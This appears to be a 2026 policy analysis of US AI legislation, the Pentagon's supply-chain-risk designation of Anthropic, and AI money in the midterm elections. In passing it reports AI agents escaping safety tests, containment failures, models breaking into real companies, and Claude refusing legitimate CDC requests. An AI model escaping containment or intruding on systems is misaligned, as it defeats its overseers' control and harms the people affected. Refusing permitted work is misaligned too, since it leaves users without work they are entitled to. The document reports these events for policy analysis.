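The FRONTIER Act would stop Tarn-5 four days after the discovery. Normally the Secretary must give a company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, but can skip this step if the danger is imminent. The order would also cover modified versions of Tarn-5 and new models trained largely on its outputs, so Tarn could not relaunch it under another name. If Tarn ignored the order, it could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

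Under the leaked draft, Tarn-5 would stay on sale until a judge ordered otherwise. A judge might act within days in an obvious emergency. But Commerce would have to repeat much of the evaluator's work in a form that could win in court, and Tarn's lawyers would contest each step. The case might also never begin, since Tarn could have hired a more lenient evaluator who missed the problem.

If the evaluator was wrong, Tarn would still be shut down under the FRONTIER Act for about five weeks before it could ask a judge to examine the evidence, although it could challenge the law itself as unconstitutional at any time. Tarn would lose about $180 million in sales if all its revenue comes from Tarn-5. The court could then overturn the final order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is a hard standard for a company to meet. The leaked draft would protect Tarn much better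 against a mistaken or vindictive official.

Which mistake is worse depends on how large the catastrophe might be. Setting aside users' losses, a suspension that costs $180 million is worthwhile if it has more than an 18% chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster. For a pandemic that does $1 trillion of damage, the threshold falls to about 0.02%. For the risks that these bills mainly address, it makes sense to let the government act first and have a court review the decision soon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act could still allow court review earlier than it does.

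The comparison reverses if Tarn builds the same model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Tarn-5 would then fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so the Secretary could not issue an emergency order, but the leaked draft would still cover it. Anthropic's bill would therefore cover more models, while the FRONTIER Act would allow stronger action on the ones it covers.

### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

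Safety advocates had expected Anthropic to ask for more than Congress was offering, not less. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He argues that the bill would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, and that judges would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it.

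Calvin's second point is a little overstated, because Commerce's petition would be entirely about the harm from leaving the model alone, and a judge could hardly ignore it. But a statute that lists only the drawbacks of acting encourages judges to give them extra weight. His first point depends on the government's existing powers, which are unclear. When the government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's top models in June, the company withdrew them from everyone to comply, according to the American Action Forum. LawAI thinks that relying on legally questionable powers, with no due process for the affected company, is a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible.

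That episode and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon make it easier to understand why the company would want a judge involved. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is more worried about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. That fear may well be justified, but a bill for the whole industry has to work under a reasonable administration as well as a hostile one, and with careless developers as well as careful ones.

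Hashim also complains about the timing. The FRONTIER Act came out before most of the public had heard about AI agents escaping from safety tests, and by October legislators were more willing to pass a strong bill. If Congress had passed Anthropic's version first, the draft's pre-emption clause would have blocked stricter state laws, including the Massachusetts evaluation rules that Anthropic had praised in August.

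The draft's critics also liked parts of it. Hashim calls its provisions on company security good, and says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act by addressing containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. After that summer's escapes, a federal bill ought to cover both. Congress could add provisions on them to the FRONTIER Act without taking anything else from Anthropic's draft.

Cimino replied within days that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz answered that the draft shows what Anthropic would accept as a compromise. That is a reasonable way to read a text that a company gives to legislators. Cimino's explanation accounts for the missing pacing rules but not for the self-certified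 evaluators or the court process, because Anthropic had proposed stronger versions of both in June.

The draft also seems to fail Anthropic's own test for pre-emption. The company had said state laws should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its June proposals, which included an agency with the power to block a release. The draft would have removed the state laws without creating such an agency.

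### Is it regulatory capture?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want rules to "cement their market position and block new competitors". Cohere, a smaller competitor, has also objected to the large companies' proposals in a published response. Pielemeier and colleagues cite Cohere on the question of who gets to define the rules.

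Regulatory capture can mean two things here. A company that wanted to shut out rivals would ask for licences, high fixed costs and few exemptions for small firms. A company that wanted comfortable rules for itself would ask for duties it already meets, lenient inspectors, slow enforcement and the removal of stricter state laws. If Anthropic were sincerely worried about catastrophe, it would want thresholds tied to the level of danger, inspectors it could not choose, regulators with powers to act quickly, and duties that would burden it.

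| Provision | What it fits best |
|---|---|
| Exemptions for small companies | Not shutting out rivals |
| Fines tied to worldwide revenue (June) | Sincere concern |
| Random assignment of evaluators (June) | Sincere concern |
| Threshold of 10²⁵ operations (leaked draft) | Shutting out rivals, or sincere concern |
| Evaluators who certify themselves (leaked draft) | Comfortable rules |
| Court approval for every suspension (leaked draft) | Comfortable rules, or fear of a hostile government |
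| State laws overridden, with little power to update the federal ones (leaked draft) | Comfortable rules |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days (November) | Sincere concern, or a truce among the leading companies |

There is little evidence that the companies are using regulation to shut out rivals. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it praised the exemptions for startups and smaller companies. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make the same point about their bill, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says that tying coverage to AI spending spares smaller innovators from unnecessary red tape. A company that has never trained a model above the computing threshold would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act. The licences Microsoft proposed in 2023 are much stronger evidence of this kind of regulatory capture, because a newcomer would have needed permission to compete.

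Mid-sized companies have a better complaint. If outside evaluation cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 0.2% from one that earns $10 billion. The leaked draft's low thresholds would therefore hurt a growing challenger more than Anthropic. They would also catch dangerous models that need less computing power, so whether the motive was safety or competitive advantage cannot be inferred from the thresholds alone.

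The waiting period is also ambiguous. It would slow the leading companies most and give others time to catch up, so it is an odd request from a leader that wants to keep its position. But companies in an expensive race can all gain from a rule that slows everyone, much as airlines might welcome a limit on flights. Sacks could fairly point to that possibility, though the waiting period would not shut anyone out.

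A search for lenient rules explains the leaked draft much better, which is closer to the safety advocates' complaint than to Sacks's. Under the draft, Anthropic would have answered to unlicensed evaluators and to a regulator that had to win in court. Fear of the current administration explains the court process about as well as a wish for leniency does, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

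Capture can also happen without any one company writing the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise what it and many others already did. Industry influence would produce this pattern, but so might cautious legislators who copy existing practice because they know companies can manage it. The industry did not get everything it wanted in Washington. The FRONTIER Act kept outside audits despite a complaint, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, about the "aggressive auditing regime" in its parent draft.

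Even clear proof that a company would benefit from a rule would not show that the rule is bad. Mandatory risk reports would suit Anthropic better than its rivals, but they would still give outsiders something to check. Companies can also benefit from the absence of rules. Cohere's framework came last in the SaferAI study, so Cohere would gain a good deal if no law set a minimum standard, and Meta would avoid delays if lawmakers heeded Zuckerberg's warning about them. Rejecting arguments because of a financial stake would therefore rule out the industry's arguments both for and against regulation.

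A company's motives matter more when it supplies facts that outsiders cannot check, such as how long a proper evaluation takes or how much a delay would cost. They are also a reason to read the details of its proposals. In June Anthropic publicly asked for an agency that could block a release, but in September it privately gave Congress a text that left the decision to a court. Anyone who didn't compare the two documents could have missed that change, whether they trusted the company or assumed the worst.

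## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the department use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Those limits came from Anthropic's usage policy, the terms its customers accept, not its safety framework. The department issued designations under two laws. A federal judge in California struck down one in August as unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, so the department can still keep Claude out of its systems.

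### From trusted supplier to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) show that the Pentagon trusted Anthropic before the dispute. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always excluded the two disputed uses. Anthropic could not technically enforce this exclusion because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

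In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit.

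Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" term. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that it is essential.

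Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to an agreement.

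### Customers, agencies and rivals

The ban on other companies threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its own contract. That contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, but Anthropic feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company in fear or confusion. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

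It is unclear how much lasting damage this did. The California court suspended the measures on 26 March. Government lawyers later cited reports of Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that its reputation had not suffered, but Judge Rita Lin gave those reports little weight because they came after her injunction. The reports still suggest that customers stayed once the immediate threat had passed.

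At least a dozen other agencies had begun cutting off Claude by early March, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. But the government soon wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Anthropic briefed officials on it, Amodei discussed it with senior White House staff on 17 April, and NASA and the NSA reportedly began deploying it. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so one part of the department was apparently adopting Mythos while others were removing Claude. By December Anthropic was also consulting the government about the encryption flaws its models had found.

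Anthropic's rivals stood to gain from its exclusion. The department had made agreements of the same size with OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025, and Hegseth's January order applied to AI contracts with any company. He told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department as Anthropic's relationship collapsed. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Amodei had an interest in criticizing a competitor's contract, but the layer probably could not block lawful uses, because that would have given OpenAI the control that Hegseth refused to leave with Anthropic.

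Some of the rivals' employees supported Anthropic in court. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned in a brief that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, also filed a brief in the Washington case. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 briefs supporting Anthropic, including ones from Catholic moral theologians, retired military officers and 149 former judges. The government won that case, though only one brief supported it.

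### Two laws and two designations

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March because the department had used two laws. One is section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, which grew out of Congress's worry in 2010 about attacks on military networks. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, the only publicly reported use of either power before this dispute was in September 2025.

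| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Similar acts, and also "manipulate" a product |
| Possible reach | Certain defence contracts | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit only |
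| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

The second designation limited what Anthropic could gain from its early victory in California. Lin suspended the first set of measures in March, but the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage military procurement during an active conflict.

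### The California ruling

Lin ruled in August that the measures violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, relying mainly on the government's own statements. Michael had written in the four-page memo justifying the designation that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

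She also found that the government's technical case had failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, which the government no longer disputed. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and distinguished Anthropic from other developers only by claiming that it could not trust the company.

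Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk, and that the decision was arbitrary. MeriTalk reports that she ruled against eight other agencies' orders to stop using Anthropic's products as well. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

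The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Its main steps were:

1. The Act covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, even with good intentions.
2. Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department cannot use old versions forever.
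3. Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's every use of Claude.
4. Any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later saw the evidence, replied and still lost.
5. The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate", which appears in the Act alongside words such as "sabotage", covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. On that reading, the Act would not apply to an honest contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

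The majority's reading does give "manipulate" a meaning that "sabotage" doesn't already cover, but that meaning is very broad. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude's ordinary commercial version refused some of its requests. Nobody had acted maliciously, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Yet under the majority's reading, training a model to refuse such requests could arguably count as manipulating it to deny a function. Refusal training and misuse filters are standard safeguards, so other developers that sell to the government have reason to worry. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty for contractors.

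The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on free speech. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252, but the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since he threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted a contract term and did not ask it to stop talking to the press. Michael's memo supports Lin, because it treats public criticism as part of the risk. The February measures also support Lin, because they reached agencies and companies with no connection to military systems. Most plausibly, the refusal triggered the response and the publicity made it harsher.

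### Who should decide what the military does with AI?

The government's strongest argument is democratic. Voters choose the president and Congress and can remove them, but they did not elect Amodei. An aircraft manufacturer does not choose which missions its planes fly. If every AI company could exclude uses it disliked, the armed forces' lawful powers would depend on private contracts and on which supplier had the best model that year.

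Such limits could also fail in an emergency. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander facing a swarm of drones may not have time to call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

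The argument about dependency is stronger than Lin allowed. She relied partly on the department's tests of each new model, but METR doubted that even Anthropic's own methods would detect a higher risk from misalignment. The department knows less about the model than Anthropic does, so if Anthropic deliberately hid a change, the department could hardly be confident of finding it.

But that problem applies to every developer of such models. Requiring a supplier to accept "all lawful uses" doesn't solve it, because a company that secretly planned to sabotage its model would have no reason to refuse. Anthropic had announced its limits in advance, which made it an inconvenient supplier, but announcing them is poor evidence that the company would secretly alter its product.

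Amodei argued that Anthropic could decide what it would sell, and that its knowledge of Claude's failures was a good reason to exclude some uses. This argument does not require a company to have a veto over military policy. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made the same point in May, saying that a government that dislikes the product can choose not to buy it.

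The surveillance limit is also a partial reply to the democratic argument. Governments can lawfully obtain many separate pieces of information about a person, and AI could combine them for millions of people before legislators had considered whether to allow it. The practice would then be lawful only because nobody had yet made a rule about it. A law passed by Congress would be a better remedy than a company's own limit, which the company could drop at any time, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Until Congress acts, though, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks available.

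The government has the better argument about who decides how the military fights. If the Pentagon had only stopped buying Claude, its contractors could still have built Claude into systems they supplied, and it had a legitimate reason to control that. But Anthropic has the better argument about the punishment. The Pentagon could have kept Claude out of particular systems without calling Anthropic a national security risk, and it had no good reason to bar a caterer at an army base from using Claude for its accounts.

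### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

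As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and the court could rehear the case without reversing the ruling.

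The September ruling leaves the 2018 Act designation in force. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Even if Anthropic wins in both courts, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude again. Anthropic would lose the label and regain the right to compete for the department's work, but Hegseth could still insist on "any lawful use" in the next contract.

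## Campaign money, public opinion and the 2026 midterm elections

People at OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposing campaign groups in the 2026 midterms. In November the main group that wanted light regulation lost almost every competitive race it entered, while the groups that wanted stricter rules did better. But Democrats won nearly everywhere, and few voters chose a candidate mainly because of AI. There is little sign that Anthropic's reputation for caution has made the public trust it more than its rivals.

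### Who paid, and for what

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Its main rival, Public First, followed some months later. Each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) traces the main groups' backers, mostly through election filings.

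| Group | Known backers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light regulation, and one federal law that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers; Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support from both parties |
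| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees; unions of teachers and professors | To make AI industry money politically toxic |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | To defeat candidates close to the AI industry |
| Dream NYC | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street | Allied with Public First |

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic donated much more, but barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The restriction kept that money out of campaign advertising, but the donations could still support the campaign indirectly, because funding a nonprofit's staff and lobbying can free other donors to pay for advertisements.

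People linked to OpenAI gave to both sides. The Brockmans donated in their own names to Leading the Future, while some OpenAI employees supported Dream NYC. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, though this remark did not address whether executives should give.

The public cannot see where some of Leading the Future's money came from. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's questions.

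Estimates of total spending by AI-focused super PACs range from $72.3 million to $79 million. In the lower estimate, which Gage uses, groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million, about 60% more than the $27.9 million spent by the industry's side. Part of those groups' money came from people who work in the industry.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where the candidates included Alex Bores, a state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, or 42% of their primary spending.

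Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties. Such a group can be effective without winning every race, as long as other politicians notice what happened to the candidates it defeated. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that doing so could bring $8 million of hostile advertising.

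But punishing Bores gained the industry little in that district, because the winner held similar views on AI. The result also doesn't show that the advertising defeated him. Outside groups spent almost twice as much supporting him as opposing him, and he might have lost anyway. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A losing candidate has reason to say so, but the industry did become more cautious afterwards. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources attribute this to public anger about AI. Leading the Future, which ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, says it is planning for 2028.

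The deterrent also failed against Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, who announced a run for Congress the same week as Bores, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Wiener won in November with Public First's support.

### Party and AI money in November

Hashim (2026) argued in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the morning after the election, that the industry's groups had done badly and the safety groups had "won big". The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. Leading the Future's largest general-election spending was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whom it supported with $4.8 million, according to press reports. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The Republicans the network supported in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

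Public First also lost most of its races with Republicans. Gage names 13 candidates whom the two networks supported, leaving aside most of Leading the Future's safe seats:

| Supported by | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network supported them. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the one successful Republican, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, also had almost $13.5 million in support from the cryptocurrency industry. Democrats had a very good year, flipping more than 40 House seats, and the table gives no sign that AI money made much difference on top of that.

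Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance have the most impressive record, since all ten candidates they opposed in the general election lost. Gage warns that most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost across the country. A Democratic wave does not explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails opposed, but one race is weak evidence of the groups' influence.

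Groups can easily inflate their win rates by backing favourites. White shows that Fairshake, which claimed success in about 92% of its races, won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

A figure from Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) has a similar problem. The article rated members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were boosters. To interpret this, readers would need to know what share of the Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts were boosters. If that share was also about 87%, being a booster made no difference.

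### How many votes did AI decide?

Few people name AI when a poll asks them to choose a single issue. In October, fewer than 0.5% of voters in a *New York Times*/Siena poll chose AI or data centres as most important to their vote, and 3% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll called AI the country's most important problem, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that 1% said AI had driven their vote, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

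Yet in NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The two results are compatible, because a voter can call any number of issues major. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more people said the same of other issues, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills and water use. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but that is poor evidence of their views on capability thresholds or outside audits.

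AI could still have mattered through other issues. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that it touched on the economy, corruption and a sense that government serves the rich. This is an inference, but the parties' behaviour gives it some support. The House Democrats' campaign arm mentioned AI and data centres in its messaging in almost half of the key battleground races. But Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who did not, according to *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026). The article attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres too. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message.

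The election's effect on AI policy depends mainly on the size of the Democratic majorities. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower pre-emption, in the first months of 2027. The bill would need President Trump's signature, and Irwin and colleagues expect the new majority to split over AI. But legislators have little to fear from voters if they regulate AI. In Cygnal's poll, even people who had not based their vote on AI put AI companies among the industries that Democrats should crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

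### What Americans think of AI companies

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys to see how much the wording matters. The size of the gap changes with the question, but all five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% were more excited and 37% chose a middle option. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% chose "too fast" to describe the pace of development.

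Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) differs from the other surveys. It found 46% of respondents favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable between 1 and 5 October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The ten-point swing in net favourability may be partly noise. People can also like a technology and worry about it, so they will give milder answers to a question about favourability than to one about concern.

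Anthropic ran the largest survey of public opinion about AI companies. It questioned 51,993 Americans and weighted the answers to match the census by age, sex, education and race, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026). The survey found that 71% wanted regulation and only 15% trusted AI companies to manage what they build. The 71% figure supports Anthropic's own campaign for regulation, but the 15% figure is more believable because it is embarrassing for any company that assesses its own risks.

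The survey also asked which harms people worried about. Job losses came first (64%), followed by dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%). Crime and surveillance came next, well ahead of AI acting on its own. Anthropic's policy sets no capability threshold for any of the top three worries, so the company could follow its framework fully without addressing them.

### Does careful conduct earn trust?

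The best company-level evidence is an August 2026 survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 by CNBC and Generation Lab. More than three-quarters of respondents did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, compared with roughly 70% for Altman and for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Anthropic tops both of the main rankings of safety practices, and Meta is well below it in each, so Amodei should have been trusted more than Zuckerberg if the public rewarded good practice.

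The gap is small, however, and the survey measured only young people's views of three executives, not the whole public's views of their companies. The results suggest that Anthropic's safety work had not given Amodei a visible advantage with this group, but they do not show that it had hurt him.

Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School offered an explanation at a *Newsweek* event, saying that executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. Amodei has given many such warnings, and critics also use them against Anthropic. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in October that the company was warning of existential risk while planning the largest share offering in history. Persily's explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it against the alternatives. By late August Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, fought the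 Pentagon in court and disclosed that its models had broken into real companies, while data centres and fears about jobs were turning people against the whole industry.

To separate these causes, a pollster would have to ask the same questions about several companies before and after a particular event. Suppose trust in Anthropic fell by four points after it disclosed its break-ins on 30 July, and trust in Google, which did not disclose its own until September, also fell by four. The disclosure would then probably not have reduced trust in Anthropic. If trust in Google fell by only one point, the disclosure would appear to have hurt Anthropic, and other companies would have a reason to avoid being open.

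Customers seem to judge the companies differently than voters do. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than 14 times the figure a year earlier, according to Hashim and colleagues. Public distrust had not stopped people from buying. But the growth does not show that businesses value caution, because they may have chosen Claude for writing good code.

### Standing among researchers

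Some of Anthropic's strongest critics share its view of the danger. In October the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving called for AI progress to stop, "starting unilaterally with Anthropic and/or OpenAI". He accepts that a unilateral pause cannot last long but considers it the right first step. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project welcomed Amodei's proposal to slow the industry down but objected that Amodei seemed unwilling to go first. Hashim and colleagues quote both.

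Anthropic's training delay a month later partly answers Kokotajlo, although forecasters in the same group thought it would gain only two or three days.

These complaints stem from a dispute over strategy. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe one camp that wants to persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities, and another that wants the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. They are not neutral, since their newsletter belongs to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the November declaration that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. But the distinction is useful, because the usual argument for safety-minded people working at frontier companies depends on the second camp being right.

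Karnofsky can defend staying at Anthropic by citing the jailbreak resistance its staff built. His critics can answer that the company's staff also made its models improve about twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate. Both can be right, since Anthropic employs people to do both kinds of work. The argument for staying is therefore stronger for someone who builds misuse filters than for someone whose work mainly makes the next model more capable.
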